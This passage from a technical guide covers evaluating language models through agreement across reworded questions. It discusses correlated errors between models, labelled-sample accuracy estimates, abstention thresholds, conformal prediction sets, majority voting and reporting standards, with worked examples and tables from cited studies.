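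Several studies have found that different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although they have no publicly stated connection. Errors matched more often between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Faulty answer keys might contribute to the matches between accurate models, since both models would be marked wrong for giving the true answer.

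*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the errors were so similar that a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

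*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence about factual recall, because an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

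The 9.6% and 87% figures have different denominators, so they conflict less than they appear to. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. The law benchmark counted only questions on which the compared models were wrong. If a second model were wrong on 11 of the first model's 100 consistent errors, and gave the same false answer in 87% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%.

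The 9.6% figure probably understates how often a second model would give the same false answer in practice. Tan and colleagues counted an overlap only if Llama repeated the error in all of its samples. If Llama gave the same false answer in 12 of 16 replies, it would not count, but an evaluator who asked once would usually see the two models agree. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B, and two equally strong models could share more errors.

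A second model can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the first model's. The larger model in the earlier example gave 820 consistent answers, of which 100 (12.2%) were wrong. Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of the right answers. If it also repeats 10% of the wrong ones, 658 answers pass both checks and 1.5% of them are wrong. If it repeats 40% of the wrong ones, 688 answers pass and 5.8% are wrong. In both cases the evaluator would also have to check 72 right answers on which the models disagreed.

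A second model will help most with errors that come from one developer's data or training. It will help least with misconceptions widespread online, and with outdated facts if both models' training data ends at about the same time. For those, the evaluator needs a reliable, current source, such as a reference work or official record.

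## Using agreement to estimate accuracy, withhold answers or vote

A model sometimes gives the same false answer to every rewording of a question, so before relying on agreement, an evaluator has to check how well it predicts accuracy on labelled questions. The number of labelled questions needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the model's accuracy, withhold its doubtful answers or choose an answer by vote.

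### Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 unlabelled questions, and the model gives the same answer to every wording of 6,000 of them. To avoid grading all 10,000, the evaluator draws 200 questions at random from those 6,000 and 200 from the other 4,000, then grades the model's answer to the original wording of each. If 88% of the answers in the first sample and 40% in the second are correct, the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 40% = 68.8%.

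Each group adds W²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of this estimate, where W is the group's share of all questions, p is its accuracy and n is its number of labels. The total is 0.36 × 0.1056/200 + 0.16 × 0.24/200 = 0.00038, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points. With 400 labels drawn at random from the whole set, the margin would be 4.5 points, and the evaluator would need about 560 labels to reach 3.8. Sampling within groups helps because the evaluator knows each group's size, so chance cannot over-represent the easy questions.

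This method carries little risk. If agreement did not predict accuracy and both groups were 68.8% accurate, the estimate would still be correct on average, and its margin of error would be 4.6 points instead of 4.5.

Using average agreement as an estimate of accuracy, without any labels, is much riskier. If agreement averages 0.5 on the 4,000 questions with varying answers, the overall average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, which is 11.2 points above the estimated accuracy. No one could work out the size of the error from the agreement scores alone, because a model with exactly the same scores could get 60% of its consistent answers and 30% of the others right, for an accuracy of 48%.

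An evaluator also cannot work out a correction on one model and apply it to another. Wu and colleagues found that, on high school statistics questions, the calibration error of paraphrase agreement ranged from 0.164 for Llama 3.1 405B to 0.808 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If agreement exceeds accuracy at every level of agreement, calibration error equals average agreement minus average accuracy.

### Withholding doubtful answers

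A system can decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when agreement falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The evaluator sets the threshold by computing both figures for each possible value on questions with known answers.

Suppose the evaluator in the example used five wordings per question and split the 4,000 questions with varying answers into two groups of 2,000. In the first group, four of the five answers to each question match, for a pairwise agreement of 0.6, and accuracy is 55%. In the second group, agreement is lower and accuracy is 25%.

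| Lowest agreement accepted | Coverage | Error rate | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 12% | 720 | 1,600 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 1,620 | 500 |
| None | 100% | 31% | 3,120 | 0 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). When c is 1, the chance must exceed 50%, so even the middle group qualifies. When c is 4, it must exceed 80%, so only the fully consistent answers qualify. When c is 9, it must exceed 90%, and no answers qualify.

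The 12% error rate is an estimate from 200 labels, with a margin of 4.5 points. An evaluator who promised an error rate below 15% would need about 320 labels from that group to be confident of keeping the promise. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one should measure its error rate again on fresh questions, because some of its apparent advantage will be luck.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) compares signals without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. In the example, ordering the answers by agreement gives an area of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for a random ordering, which equals the model's overall accuracy.

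### The floor under the error rate

Full agreement is the strictest threshold, so the error rate in the example cannot go below 12% with these five wordings. More wordings might expose some of the 720 errors. But if the model would repeat 500 of them however the question was worded, the error rate would stay at 8.7% or more, even if every consistently right answer remained consistent.

Repeated sampling also leaves some errors undetected. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers per question from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. All three supported the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine audited errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A system that required unanimous support would have accepted those six wrong answers, including a false claim about a boxer and another about the origin of the ambulance.

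In the same study, the models' stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet, against 0.765 and 0.790 for support from three samples. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, but they differ sharply from the near-chance results for stated confidence that Wu and colleagues found in other models. Stated confidence is therefore worth testing as an additional signal. However, changing only the wording of the prompt moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

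### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, but it returns a set of possible answers instead of one. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions. In one version, an option's score is 1 minus its average probability across wordings, so more probable options score lower. The evaluator calculates the right option's score on each labelled question and sets the threshold near the top of those scores. With 99 labelled questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold.

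The set will then contain the right option at least 90% of the time, averaged over questions. Xin and colleagues call this rate coverage, which is different from the share of questions answered. A system could answer only when the set has a single option, but fewer than 90% of those answers might be right, because the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions.

Consistently wrong answers make the sets larger. Suppose an evaluator scored each option by the share of wordings that produced it, and on more than 10% of the labelled questions no wording produced the right option. The threshold would then admit even options that no wording produced. The guarantee would hold, but every set would contain all the options and so be useless for narrowing down the answer.

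The guarantee also assumes that labelled and new questions come from the same source. It can fail if the labelled questions have a benchmark's wording and the new ones are in users' words. Xin and colleagues prove that rewording both restores the guarantee if rewording a question twice gives the same range of results as rewording it once. A rewriter that drifts further from the original meaning each time would not meet this condition. On seven benchmarks, the sets generally contained the right option about as often as intended, even when the researchers had reworded only the test questions beforehand.

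The sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, while averaging over wordings mainly made the sets more stable. The main version of the method therefore needs labels and access to the model's internals.

### How many wordings to use

The first few extra answers improve the prediction of accuracy most. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this for repeated samples of one wording. Averaged over three models on psychology questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Combining agreement between two samples with the model's stated confidence gave 0.755, higher than agreement alone among eight.

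Rewording probably follows a similar curve. In tests by Yang and colleagues, about five wordings gave the best Brier score. The neutral-sentence method of Wu and colleagues needs more answers, since its estimates settled only after about 20 samples.

Full agreement is also easier to reach with fewer wordings. If a model gives its main answer to 80% of wordings and another answer to the rest, its answers to three randomly chosen wordings will all match 52% of the time, compared with 33% for five wordings and 11% for ten. An evaluator who changes the number of wordings must therefore set the threshold again.

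The evaluator also has to choose between fixed (greedy) and random decoding. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording with fixed decoding matches or beats every other combination, but the results in their tables are mixed. With the best kind of rewording in each case, fixed decoding had the better Brier score in five of nine comparisons and random decoding in four. The rewording settings also differed between the two, so the main reason to prefer fixed decoding is that its results are easier to interpret and repeat.

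Asking 10,000 questions in five wordings each requires 50,000 answers, plus 40,000 rewrites whose meaning must be checked. A system that accepts only full agreement can try the wordings one at a time and stop at the first different answer. If the 4,000 questions with varying answers took three answers each on average, the total would fall to 42,000 answers. Stopping early would lose the finer agreement levels, which matter only if the evaluator is considering a lower threshold.

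### Voting on answers and voting on grades

When a model's answers differ across wordings of a question, a system can return the most common answer instead of withholding one. Faghih and colleagues report accuracy by majority, as well as accuracy on the original wording, on at least one wording and on every wording.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Majority grade | At least one wording | Every wording |
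|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 16.3% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 56.3% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 50.8% | 68.3% | 31.9% |

For 13 models without long reasoning, tested on these two benchmarks, taking the majority lowered accuracy in 17 of 26 comparisons, raised it in five and left it unchanged in four. Faghih and colleagues took the majority over grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), which a deployed system could not do because grading requires the answer key. The results therefore don't directly test voting as a deployed system would use it.

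Voting on the grades and voting on the answers can give different results. Suppose five wordings of the question about Anne Redpath's place of death produce Edinburgh, the correct answer, twice and London, Glasgow and Southampton once each. The majority grade is "incorrect" because three of the five answers are wrong, but Edinburgh wins the vote on the answers with two votes.

Ties aside, a vote on answers does at least as well as a vote on grades if the matching rule groups all right answers together. This is because when "correct" is the most common grade, the right answer has more votes than all the wrong answers combined. A vote on answers can succeed only if at least one wording produces the right answer. These limits put GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA under such a vote between 16.3% and 31.0%, so voting could raise or lower its original accuracy of 19.8%.

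Abstentions explain much of the fall in GPT-4o's correct answers from 19.8% to 16.3% under majority voting. Its share of "not attempted" grades rose from 55.8% to 65.6%, while wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 18.1%. Of the questions it attempted, it answered 47% correctly, up slightly from 45%. A system that ignored abstentions when counting votes would answer more questions, though probably with more errors.

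Yang and colleagues voted on answers, but their best rewording method was less accurate than the model's original answers in eight of nine comparisons. These losses may be due more to poor rewordings than to voting.

Voting favours the answer a model already gives most often. If the model gives the right answer to 60% of wordings and one wrong answer to the other 40%, a majority vote across five wordings is right 68% of the time. If the shares are reversed, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting should help most when the right answer is usually the most common one, and it cannot correct an error that recurs in most wordings. An evaluator can test this by comparing voted and original answers on the same labelled questions.

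The last two columns of the table do not describe accuracy that users would experience. A user would benefit from a right answer on at least one wording only if they knew which answer to pick. Both measures also depend on the number of wordings, since each added wording can only raise accuracy on at least one wording and lower accuracy on all of them. If a model had an independent 80% chance of being right on each wording, it would be right on all wordings for 51% of questions with three wordings and 11% of questions with ten.

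### Asking the model to reword the question itself

Faghih and colleagues also tried a method they call self-paraphrasing. In a single prompt, they ask the model to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer. The method doesn't use a vote or an agreement score. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that the share of correct answers rose in six of them. Each cell below gives the result with ordinary prompting first.

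| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 / 12.3 | 39.5 / 68.2 | 51.3 / 19.4 | 19 / 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 / 41.8 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 10.6 / 8.0 | 44 / 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 / 18.4 | 25.5 / 18.9 | 53.6 / 62.7 | 45 / 49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 / 5.8 | 39.2 / 54.0 | 56.7 / 40.2 | 9 / 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 10.8 | 95.3 / 87.2 | 21 / 16 |
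| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 / 1.1 | 2.4 / 21.8 | 97.2 / 77.1 | 17 / 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 / 4.0 | 48.3 / 76.3 | 49.0 / 19.7 | 5 / 5 |

For most of these models, the gain came with a large increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 attempted nearly 32 more questions per 100, although the prompt included an instruction to say when it didn't know. It got about 3 more right and 29 more wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, its score falls from −30 to −56.

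Only GPT-4.1 improved fairly clearly, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no change in wrong ones. GPT-4o, the one model counted as a failure, became more selective and made fewer errors. To show that the paraphrases themselves help, a study would need a control prompt that discourages abstention to the same degree without asking for paraphrases.

### One right answer among many wordings

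Faghih and colleagues count a right answer on at least one wording as evidence of knowledge, on the grounds that a lucky guess on an open question is unlikely. But models favor some answers when they guess, which can make a lucky guess more likely. For example, a model with no other information about a Scottish painter could easily answer that she died in Edinburgh, which might be correct.

The strength of the evidence depends on this guessing rate. Suppose a model knows the answer to 10% of the questions it fails in their original wording, but retrieves it on only 30% of rewordings. It guesses on the other 90% of questions. The table shows how often a right answer would reflect knowledge, with eight rewordings of each question.

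| Chance that one guess is right | Right at least once | Right at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 24% | 90% |

The argument holds if the guessing rate is 0.1%. At 5%, about three-quarters of the questions with a right answer would have one only because of lucky guessing, so an evaluator would need to see the right answer several times before treating it as knowledge.

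Questions about invented people can also help estimate the guessing rate. If the model gives "Edinburgh" for 20% of invented Scottish painters, one "Edinburgh" for Anne Redpath is weak evidence that the answer wasn't a guess. Another useful control is to resample the original wording the same number of times. If the right answer appears just as often, rewording did not help retrieve it.

### What a report of the test should state

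To judge the result of such a test, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model version, the decoding settings and whether the model reasoned before answering
- where the questions came from, how many wordings each had, who or what wrote them, and how many changed the meaning in a sample checked by people
- the rule for matching answers, and whether the agreement score and any vote used the answers or their grades
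- how often the model abstained, and how the score treated abstentions
- accuracy on the original wording and by majority, with accuracy on at least one and on every wording if the number of wordings is also given
- accuracy at each level of agreement, with the number of labels behind it, and especially the error rate among fully consistent answers
- for any threshold, its coverage and error rate on questions that played no part in choosing it
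- the number of queries per question, and the result of spending the same number on repeated samples of the original wording
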